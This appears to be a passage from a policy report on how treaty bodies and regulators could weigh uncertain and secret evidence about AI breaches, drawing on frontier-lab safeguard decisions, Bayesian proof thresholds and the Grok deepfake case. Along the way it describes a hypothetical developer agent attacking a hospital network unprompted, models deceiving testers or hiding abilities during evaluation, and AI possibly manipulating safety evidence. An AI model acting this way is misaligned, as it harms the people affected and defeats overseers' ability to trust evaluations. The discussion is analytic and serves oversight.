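A government could still act on these judgements. Safer laboratories and better controls on the wildlife trade are worth having whether the laboratory explanation is 30% or 70% probable, but punishing China for a laboratory accident would need far better evidence. The agencies were more useful on the gravest charge, because they all agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon.

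### How the two AI panels express doubt

Two international panels now assess AI for governments. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that it is "plausible" that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. Like Kent's bare "possible", this excludes none of the three outcomes and gives no odds, though it may well be the honest answer. Elsewhere their summary comes closer to the IPCC's ratings of evidence. For example, they call some criminal uses of AI well documented but say that systematic data on how common they are remains limited.

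The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings of its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). That phrase covers the whole report, whereas the IPCC rates agreement on each finding. The UN panel writes that AI models "are capable of active deception" but "may understand when they are being tested". The wording doesn't show whether "may" reflects weaker evidence, disagreement among members, or just style. The panel has time to grade its main findings separately for its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 according to a United Nations (2026) press release.

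### A model statement

Suppose a treaty forbids autonomous attacks by a developer's AI agents, and a technical panel investigates the attack on a hospital described earlier. Using the American terms, it could report:

> It is almost certain (95–99%) that someone or something broke into the hospital's network on 3 April and shut down its records. We have high confidence in this estimate because the hospital and its internet provider kept separate logs that match. If there was an attack, it is likely (70–80%) that the developer's agent carried it out and that nobody told it to. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because the traffic came from the developer's data centre, but only the developer holds the agent's logs, and an intruder could have used its account. If the agent acted in this way, it is very likely (85–95%) that the treaty's ban on autonomous attacks applies. We have moderate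 confidence in this estimate because an employee had switched off a safeguard and states have not agreed whether such an attack counts as autonomous. Overall, it is likely (57–75%) that the developer breached the treaty. One of our seven members puts the figure below 50% and gives reasons in an annex. The data centre's login records could change our estimate more than any other evidence.

The low end of the overall range is the product of the three low ends (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.85), and the high end is the product of the three high ends (0.99 × 0.80 × 0.95). The panel has to print this range because many readers would otherwise remember "very likely" from the paragraph on the breach and forget that it was conditional.

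An advisory panel can reasonably give a probability that there was a breach. The body that decides the case shouldn't assign a probability to the meaning of "autonomous", because its job is to settle that meaning. If it rules that the word doesn't cover this attack, there was no breach, however good the logs are. If it rules that the word does, only the first two estimates remain, and the overall probability rises to 67–79%.

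### False precision

Critics of stating confidence in numbers say it makes a guess look like a measurement. The UK government gives this as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language "a bogus precision".

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested the worry on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Rounding the forecasters' numbers to the categories recommended for intelligence analysts made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions had carried information. Vague words don't remove the error either, because they leave each reader to supply a number, and the experiments show that readers do this badly.

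The critics are right about a panel with no track record. Friedman's forecasters answered questions that events would settle, so their accuracy could be checked. A panel on its first AI incident has no such record to justify a range as narrow as "70–80%". It should widen the range when its evidence is poor, say that the range is a judgement, and follow the IPCC in giving no number when the evidence is limited and its members disagree.

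### Room to avoid deciding

A government can quote only "likely" from a finding if it wants to act, or only "moderate confidence" if it doesn't. Kent saw that analysts also chose wording that suited them, using phrases like "serious possibility" to escape responsibility for a judgement. Under Directive 203, analysts are now told not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

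But governments can avoid acting on an unqualified finding too. The Security Council did nothing after the IAEA's Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011. A graded report leaves less room for evasion if the treaty sets the required probability in advance and makes the deciding body vote yes or no within, say, 60 days. The model statement would support a breach finding if the treaty required more than 50%, but not if it required 90%. Governments could still vote against the evidence, but the panel's probability would be on the record.

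## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards decision and the costs of each kind of error

Treaty drafters need a reason for requiring a probability of 50%, 90% or some other number, and the usual one is the harm that each kind of mistake would do. Two AI companies weighed mistakes this way in 2025, when they tightened safeguards on new models without having found that the models were dangerous.

### What Anthropic could not rule out

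Anthropic's policy at the time matched a model's safeguards to its abilities. The baseline was AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). A model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model" but could not rule out that it was.

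The most direct test was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to a ratio of 2.8 and significantly higher from 5. It compared Opus 4 with a smaller model, Sonnet 4, which it released at the same time under ASL-2:

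| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Under 50% rules the danger out, over 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 stayed on the acceptable side of the line in the planning trial, and every participant's plan contained a critical failure. Anthropic still thought the result was too close to rule out the danger. That was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8, and chance can easily move the average of ten people by that much.

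The upper line had a different problem. Even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's 25%, so this trial could not have produced a ratio of 5, however dangerous the model was. (Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant the difference between the two scores.)

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said of the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic called the step precautionary and said it might reverse the decision. Its policy probably left it less choice than that suggests. According to Anthropic's announcement, a model needed stricter safeguards if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one.

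The safeguards had modest drawbacks. Filters scanned users' questions and the model's answers and blocked a narrow class of material about weapons. They used some extra computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate work. Anthropic also tightened its security against theft of the model's weights.

### OpenAI's decision in July

OpenAI did much the same on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. It applied its safeguards for "High" capability even though, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold of being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

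The evidence was again mixed. On a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat earlier models but scored below the median expert's 42%. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Outside experts thought the agent could help users substantially, but they also found wrong details that could set back people with some experience by months.

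OpenAI gave a reason that Anthropic had not emphasised. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, but these small improvements could add up and carry a model over the threshold. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor would miss this. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.

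### The rules in late 2026

By February 2026 OpenAI was also applying this approach to cybersecurity, but not to autonomy, so the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on who had to prove what.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For more capable models, it has replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a recommendation that all developers make "a strong argument" that their systems won't cause catastrophic harm. It won't commit to this alone, because if a careful developer stops, AI development may be left to careless ones.

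If Anthropic is in the lead, it does promise to delay a highly capable model until it can make that argument, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic may therefore continue when it is unsure about its competitors, whereas in 2025 it had to do more because it was unsure about its own model. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February rewrite, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company wouldn't keep. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

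Another threshold in the policy, for AI that speeds up AI research, is met if Anthropic observes *or expects* AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and not on current ones. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. A forecast may be good enough evidence here because crossing this threshold breaks no rule and only calls for more protection, whereas a court would rarely accept a forecast as proof of a violation. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced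 AI models to improve safety*).

### Making the developer prove safety

The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must add safeguards if tests are inconclusive about whether a model has passed a threshold. If an accuser had to prove the danger instead, the same results would not require added safeguards.

Several proposals would put this burden on developers in advance. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted developers to demonstrate safety convincingly, but did not say who would judge. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate. It also calls for "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the safety analysis, because those systems might manipulate the evidence.

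*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Developers would have to produce evidence that outsiders could check. This asks less of them than proving safety, but it would be easier to enforce. Amodei also wants limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a strong argument looks like. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, makes eight main claims with different degrees of confidence. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A critic can challenge each claim separately, which is harder with a general assurance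 that a model is safe. But Anthropic still judges its own argument unless someone outside the company can reject it.

### The case against

A developer can't prove that a model will never do something, so a rule that demanded certainty would prevent every release. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since a better prompt or a longer run might reveal more. By the rule used earlier for AISI's clean runs, 3,000 clean runs exclude only failure rates above about one in 1,000. A popular model is used far more than 3,000 times a day, so rarer failures could still occur.

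The burden also means that developers face stricter safeguards when the tests are too limited to clear a model. Anthropic's previous model had already beaten human experts on one virology test, so the company could no longer use that test to clear any new model. Anthropic conceded that it wasn't sure how an advantage measured in a trial translates to the real world. If tests become too easy faster than anyone can replace them, "cannot rule out" will eventually apply to every model, whether or not it is dangerous. Large companies can pay for better trials, while small ones may have to accept the stricter safeguards or leave the market.

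The best reply is that the developer is usually in the best position to improve the tests, and would benefit from testing badly if the accuser had the burden of proof. This argument works well for a company answering questions about its own model, but less well for a government that a rival accuses of running a secret project, because no test of a known model can show that a hidden one doesn't exist. Iraq, similarly, could not prove that it had destroyed certain weapons, even though it had.

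Much of the objection disappears if "rule out" means getting the probability below a stated level. That level can be set by comparing how harmful the two possible mistakes would be.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a breach happened, C1 the cost of a false finding, and C2 the cost of a missed breach. If the body acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is better when

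p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1, which is the same as **p > C1 / (C1 + C2)**.

If both mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, the balance of probabilities. Suppose a regulator is considering a two-week pause on a model. Pausing a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, and leaving a dangerous one running does 9. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

After the pause, the regulator considers banning the developer from the market. A wrongful ban does 9 units of harm. Failing to ban a guilty developer does only 1, because the pause has dealt with the immediate danger. The threshold for a ban is therefore 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. A regulator that is 40% sure of the developer's guilt should order the pause and refuse the ban. These decisions are consistent because they require different levels of proof.

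C2 should include only the harm the measure would prevent. If the pause would prevent a third of the harm, because copies of the model are running elsewhere, C2 falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises to 25%.

Anthropic published no such figures for Opus 4, but its decision fits the formula. Needless safeguards would have used some computing power and inconvenienced some biologists, while missing a real danger could have led to many deaths. If missing the danger was 99 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the safeguards were worth having at any probability of danger above 1%.

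### What a positive test proves

To use a threshold, a body has to turn test results into a probability. Bayes' rule does this by multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 2% of developers have crossed a red line. A test catches 90% of those that have and wrongly flags 5% of those that haven't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. The odds before the test are 2 to 98. After a positive result they are 36 to 98, which is a probability of about 27%.

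Many people expect something closer to 90%. It is easier to see why the answer is so low by imagining 10,000 developers, of which 200 have crossed the line and 9,800 haven't:

| Result | Guilty developers flagged | Innocent developers flagged | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Two positives, independent tests | 162 | about 25 | 87% |
| Two positives, half of false alarms from a shared flaw | 162 | about 251 | 39% |
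| Two positives, second test always repeats the first | 180 | 490 | 27% |

Innocent developers so outnumber guilty ones that even a test with a 5% error rate wrongly flags more innocent developers than there are guilty ones. A second independent test clears most of those wrongly flagged developers.

The shared flaw might be an AI grader, used by both laboratories, that mistakes harmless commands for an attack. If the grader causes half of each test's false alarms, both tests wrongly flag the same 245 innocent developers, plus about six more by coincidence. A breach is then less likely than not, even when both tests flag a developer. Many investigators would still report the 87%, because each test's error rate looks fine when they measure it separately.

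Given the costs above, one positive test would justify the two-week pause but not the ban. Two independent positive tests would still fall slightly short of the 90% needed for the ban.

The assumption that 2% of developers have crossed the line matters as much as the test does. If the share were 20%, one positive result would mean an 82% probability that the developer had crossed it. A developer with a clean record can fairly object to a starting figure based on its competitors' conduct, so the body should publish the figure and show how the probability changes with a different one.

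If a breach is 50% likely beforehand, one clean result from this test lowers the probability to about 10%, and a second independent one lowers it to about 1%. A developer could therefore meet a 1-in-50 standard with two such results, without proving with certainty that no breach occurred. But if the model recognises the test and hides its abilities, so that the test catches only 30% of breaches, one clean result lowers the probability only to 42%.

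### Why courts ask for more

Courts tend to require more proof for graver charges, and the International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest. The formula does not by itself justify this, because missing a graver breach also does more harm. If the harm from a false finding and the harm from a missed breach both rise tenfold, the threshold stays the same. It should rise only if the harm from a false finding grows faster.

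A court that rules on a massacre years later can't prevent it. Missing a breach at that point mainly deprives victims of compensation and weakens deterrence, while a false finding does the unusual damage that defenders of the strict standard fear. But if a regulator waits for better proof while an AI agent is still operating, it may allow more attacks. Courts can issue temporary orders in such emergencies, but they keep the demanding standard for the final judgment.

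Treaty drafters could set the threshold by the consequence and not by the gravity of the charge. With purely illustrative costs, the scale might look like this:

| Consequence | Cost of imposing it wrongly | Cost of withholding it wrongly | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs and admit inspectors | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Two-week pause | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Compensation for damage | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Ban from the market | 9 | 1 | 90% |

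If 2% of developers cross the line, the probability that any given developer has crossed it exceeds the 1% threshold before any testing. All developers should then have to keep logs, even without an accusation. The threshold for a pause is harder to set, because investors and journalists may treat a pause as a guilty verdict and a regulator may keep renewing it. Both make a wrongful pause more harmful, so the threshold should rise accordingly.

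### Effects on future conduct

The formula treats the number of breaches as fixed, but the standard of proof can change that number. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that a legal system should choose its standard of proof by how the standard affects behaviour. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that might look suspicious.

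Suppose a rule deters developers so well that only 0.2% of them cross the line. The probability of a breach after a positive test is then only 3.5%, and under the formula the regulator should stop ordering pauses on positive tests. Once developers noticed, breaches would probably increase again. To keep the deterrent, the regulator may have to commit to acting on positive tests even when most of the developers it pauses are innocent. This policy is hard to defend to a paused developer, and it is easier to accept for short pauses with compensation than for bans.

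For AI, the harmless conduct that penalties might discourage includes testing. Most of the evidence about Opus 4 came from trials that Anthropic ran or commissioned. If a regulator could have fined Anthropic based on those trials, the company would have had a reason to run fewer of them or publish less. Regulators should therefore be slow to punish a developer based on its own tests, and should have a separate penalty for failing to test.

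### Enormous imagined harms

Some people believe that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. If a missed breach is a million times worse than a false finding, the threshold for action is a probability of about one in a million, and almost any rumour would justify action. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, the American vice-president Dick Cheney argued similarly after the attacks of September 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

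The formula doesn't support this. Under it, a 1% chance can justify a precaution with little downside, but it never amounts to a finding that the thing happened. A response that could do serious harm needs a higher probability because that harm counts too, and it can be enormous, as the invasion of Iraq showed. A government that bombed a rival's data centre over a false alarm might start a war between nuclear powers.

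A body can also require evidence about the particular developer, with a likelihood ratio well above 1, before it takes any measure against that developer alone. A rival's anonymous tip usually wouldn't qualify, since rivals can send tips about innocent laboratories just as easily. A fear that applies equally to every developer is a reason to make a general rule, not to accuse one of them. Anthropic's decision would have met this requirement. A biological attack would be just as terrible with help from Sonnet 4 as from Opus 4, but Anthropic put only Opus 4 under ASL-3 because Opus 4's results were more worrying.

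## Evidence too dangerous or too secret to publish

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). Nobody had accused either company of a breach, but the statement posed the same problem as a breach finding based on secret evidence, because outsiders had to decide how far to believe a claim they couldn't examine.

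### What outsiders could check

Both companies publicly said they would switch to the new standards several years earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027. Switching early is expensive, so they probably believed their findings, though they could still have been mistaken.

Most of the rest was guesswork, collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said someone had briefed his company, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods on today's web, were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was "broken". Cryptographers can use that word to mean merely that an attack is faster than it should be. The Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, was not broken.

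The US National Security Agency published guidance telling operators to remove certain cryptographic methods, and the engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from it that an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves existed. But according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), those methods lacked approval for government use anyway. Their inclusion in the guidance is therefore weak evidence that anyone has broken them.

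On 3 December, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). They were right that there was no public evidence, but people who knew more were withholding evidence.

### Britain's confirmation

The same day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse was confirming a warning that the NSA and two other US agencies had issued the day before. The companies' statement came two days later.

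Whitehouse's confirmation added some weight to the claim. AI companies benefit from a reputation for powerful models, whereas the NCSC sells none and would embarrass itself by vouching for a mistake. It is also part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which employs mathematicians who could check an attack. If they worked through this one, it hardly matters that it came from the Americans, because a mathematical argument is equally valid whoever supplies it. But Whitehouse didn't say how the NCSC had checked it. If the agency simply trusted the briefing, its confirmation only repeated the American judgement, much like most NATO members' endorsement of the finding on Russia's missile.

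His other claims are harder to check than his claim of validity. Nobody can be sure that a discovery is new without knowing what every secret agency has found, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. Whether there is an immediate threat depends on what hostile states can do. The American agencies reached their reassuring view of the threat "in consultation with" the companies, so it isn't independent of them.

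The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed results "reported by Anthropic" and expressed confidence only in its own post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks those results came from separate research that Anthropic had already published. If so, NIST confirmed nothing about the secret findings.

### Ways to test evidence without publishing it

Anthropic didn't always keep such findings secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, neither of which affected systems in use. When publication would be dangerous, a deciding body has several other options:

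| Method | What it can prove | Whom outsiders must trust | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared panel | Experts who read the evidence agree with the finding | Whoever chose and cleared the experts | Works |
| Sealed annex | Written evidence exists, and selected readers can check it | The body that wrote it and the readers | Works |
| Repetition by a second institute | The result is not one team's mistake | Both institutes, and the developer for supplying the same model | Works if the developer gives access |
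| Inspection on the developer's premises | The records there support the claim | The inspectors, and the developer not to hide records | Works if the developer agrees |
| Secure hardware | A genuine chip ran a particular program | The chip's maker, and whoever guards the machine | On sale, but vulnerable to tampering |
| Cryptographic proof | A computation gave the stated result | The proof system and the people who worded the claim | Works for small computations, research for the largest models |

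A cleared panel can't be more independent than the people who choose it. Soghoian understands that the outsiders who know about the December findings are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the NSA may also require security clearances for this kind of research and a first look at the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such work. A government that grants all the clearances can exclude its critics. Under a treaty, the accuser and the accused could each name one expert, and those two could choose a third.

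A sealed annex takes fewer resources. The OPCW put its full analysis of the Ltamenah sarin in an annex that only member states could read. The body that writes the annex should also publish a cryptographic hash of it, so that nobody can change it unnoticed. If the two AI companies had published hashes of their research papers on 5 December, they could later have proved that they had the papers by that date, though not that the papers were right.

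Having a second institute repeat the test is a stronger check, but it creates a second place from which someone could steal the dangerous material. If inspectors work on the developer's premises, no copy needs to leave, but they depend on the developer to show them everything.

Secure hardware could let a developer and an inspector run a test without showing each other their secrets. The developer loads its model into a protected part of a processor, and the inspector loads the test. The chip calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then check which test produced the score. Cloud companies already rent out such processors.

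However, an attack called TEE.fail showed in October 2025 that someone could extract those signing keys and forge the reports by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which an accused developer has in its own data centre. A tribunal should therefore use a machine that a neutral party guards.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince a reader that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. For a complete break of a signature scheme, a simple challenge can achieve nearly the same result. A panel creates a new pair of keys, gives the company only the public one, and asks it to sign a message the panel chooses. If the company succeeds, it has shown that it can forge signatures, and the panel has learned nothing about how. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results*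 (2026) that a complete break is very easy to verify by running it, whereas a subtle speed-up is not. An attack that cuts a billion years of computing to a million years is a real discovery, but nobody can run it to completion. The company could attack a version with shorter keys, but outsiders would have to trust that the method also works on longer ones.

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a quantum program of a stated size for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography, while keeping the program secret. The drawback is that rivals still learn that the problem can be solved.

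Proving what a large AI model did is much harder. *zkLLM* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model with 13 billion parameters, and an agent's run can involve many thousands of steps by a much larger model. Such a proof also covers only the computation, so if a developer feeds a false log into a correct program, the proof will be valid but the answer will be worthless. Someone must also check that the formal claim means what people think it means, a problem Green raises about computer-checked proofs of attacks.

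### Evaluators inside the companies

For now, outsiders mostly learn about secret AI evidence from people whom the companies let in. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get employee-like access. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed an Anthropic risk report under older terms, Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether.

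In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. METR therefore works inside both companies, so outsiders rely heavily on one small organisation.

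METR's first large assessment at Anthropic shows how useful such access can be. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that it thought this more likely too high than too low, but that it also called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Publishing Anthropic's doubt would hardly have helped a criminal or a competitor, and readers of the public version couldn't have known about it.

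In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. They could disagree with Anthropic publicly but couldn't show most of the evidence that had persuaded them. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

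These terms are adequate for a public risk assessment but would be a poor basis for a breach finding, because the accused company could edit the evidence against it. The deciding body should receive the evaluators' full text under seal, with redactions only in the public version. The arrangements are also voluntary, and a company facing a serious charge might end them, so a treaty would have to require companies to grant access.

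### What the accused may see

Keeping evidence from the public is different from keeping it from the accused. A developer usually already has the transcripts in which its agent wrote an attack, so hiding them from it protects nobody. It is harder to decide whether to show the developer evidence from other sources, such as a spy agency or an insider whose identity could be exposed.

European courts have limited the use of secret evidence. *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to answer them. A hearing was unfair if the government disclosed only general assertions and the decision rested solely or decisively on secret material.

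The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Kadi II* (2013), a case about a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Judges could read secret evidence and let the authorities give him only a summary. If the authorities refused to show the evidence to the court, it had to decide without it.

Those cases concerned individuals, and a company facing a fine arguably needs less protection. But withholding evidence from the accused also makes mistakes more likely, because the accused often knows the innocent explanation. Evidence should therefore not be decisive in a breach finding if the accused has never had a chance to answer its substance.

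A summary of the evidence can be enough if it is specific. A developer accused only of "unauthorised cyber activity this spring" can do little to respond, but it can check its own records if it is told that traffic from a named data centre entered a hospital's network between 2 and 4 a.m. on 3 April. However, those details may identify an informant.

A cleared advocate can read the secret material and argue for the accused. In Britain, such advocates generally can't discuss the case with the people they represent after reading it, unless they get permission. An advocate could therefore challenge the chain of custody but couldn't ask the developer whether a data centre mentioned in the evidence was switched off for repairs. The advocate can ask the developer some questions before reading the material, and a judge can approve later ones that don't reveal the source. If the accuser can't safely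 let even a cleared advocate test the evidence this way, the body can use it as a lead but should leave it out of the finding.

### Dangerous material and trade secrets

In its October announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons for not publishing everything about its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity justifies much less secrecy. A leaked trade secret costs its owner money, but a court can order compensation and AI methods go out of date quickly, whereas nobody can recall a recipe for a pathogen once it is published.

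A company shouldn't be able to keep trade secrets from the deciding body. The other side's outside lawyers and experts can read them under a confidentiality order, as they do in patent cases, and the body can publish them after a fixed period. If the material is dangerous, even a cleared panel should see only what it needs to decide the case. For example, an attack log may prove the breach without the code that would let someone repeat the attack.

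Some evidence also becomes less dangerous to publish over time. Once the internet has moved to post-quantum cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish most of their attacks, and anyone could check the December claims. The companies might still have to wait, because spies may have stored encrypted messages to read later.

It can be hard to tell whether a redaction is meant to protect safety or commercial interests. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that fears an AI race may sincerely consider this a safety reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same redactions. The company accused of crossing a red line shouldn't make the final decision about whether a redaction is justified on safety grounds.

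An outside reader can check redactions by sampling them. Suppose a company blacks out 200 passages and 20 of them contain nothing dangerous or commercially valuable. A reader who checks 20 passages at random has about an 89% chance of finding at least one needless redaction. If the reader finds one, the company should have to justify all 200.

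## Interim measures before a final finding: the Grok case and court orders

An interim measure is a temporary order that a body makes before its final decision on the facts. In January 2026 several governments took such measures against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people. Users needed only a photograph and a short instruction to make an image of someone undressed. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users made and spread at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Almost eleven months later, Britain and the European Union still have not decided whether X broke their rules.

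### From the first notices to the first injunction

| Date (2026) | Measure | Evidence behind it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | Images on X, and doubts about X's compliance | Runs to the end of 2026 |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | Misuse to make pornographic deepfakes without consent | Lifted conditionally at the start of February |
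| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | Repeated misuse, and X's replies to two formal notices | Lifted on 23 January |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opens an inquiry | Reports of illegal images, and X's explanation | Open |
| 26 January | The Commission opens a formal investigation | Risks that "seem to have materialised" | Open |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court bans Grok from undressing Dutch residents | A video made with Grok shortly before the hearing | Fines for each day of non-compliance |

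Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. According to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC bars access to Elon Musk’s Grok over explicit images* (2026), X's answers relied mainly on users reporting explicit images, and the regulator blocked Grok as a "preventive and proportionate" step. The regulator had received only 17 complaints, but to act it needed to know only that Grok could produce such images and that X had no adequate plan to prevent this.

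On 15 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reports that Malaysia restored access eight days later, after a meeting at which X gave "initial assurances". Indonesia kept its block a little longer, then lifted it after accepting a letter from X describing its plans. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes an official who promised continuous checks and a new block if X broke its commitments.

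Neither government reported testing Grok before it lifted the block. They probably should have tested it, since an official could have tried the forbidden instructions in an afternoon, using photographs of consenting colleagues. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

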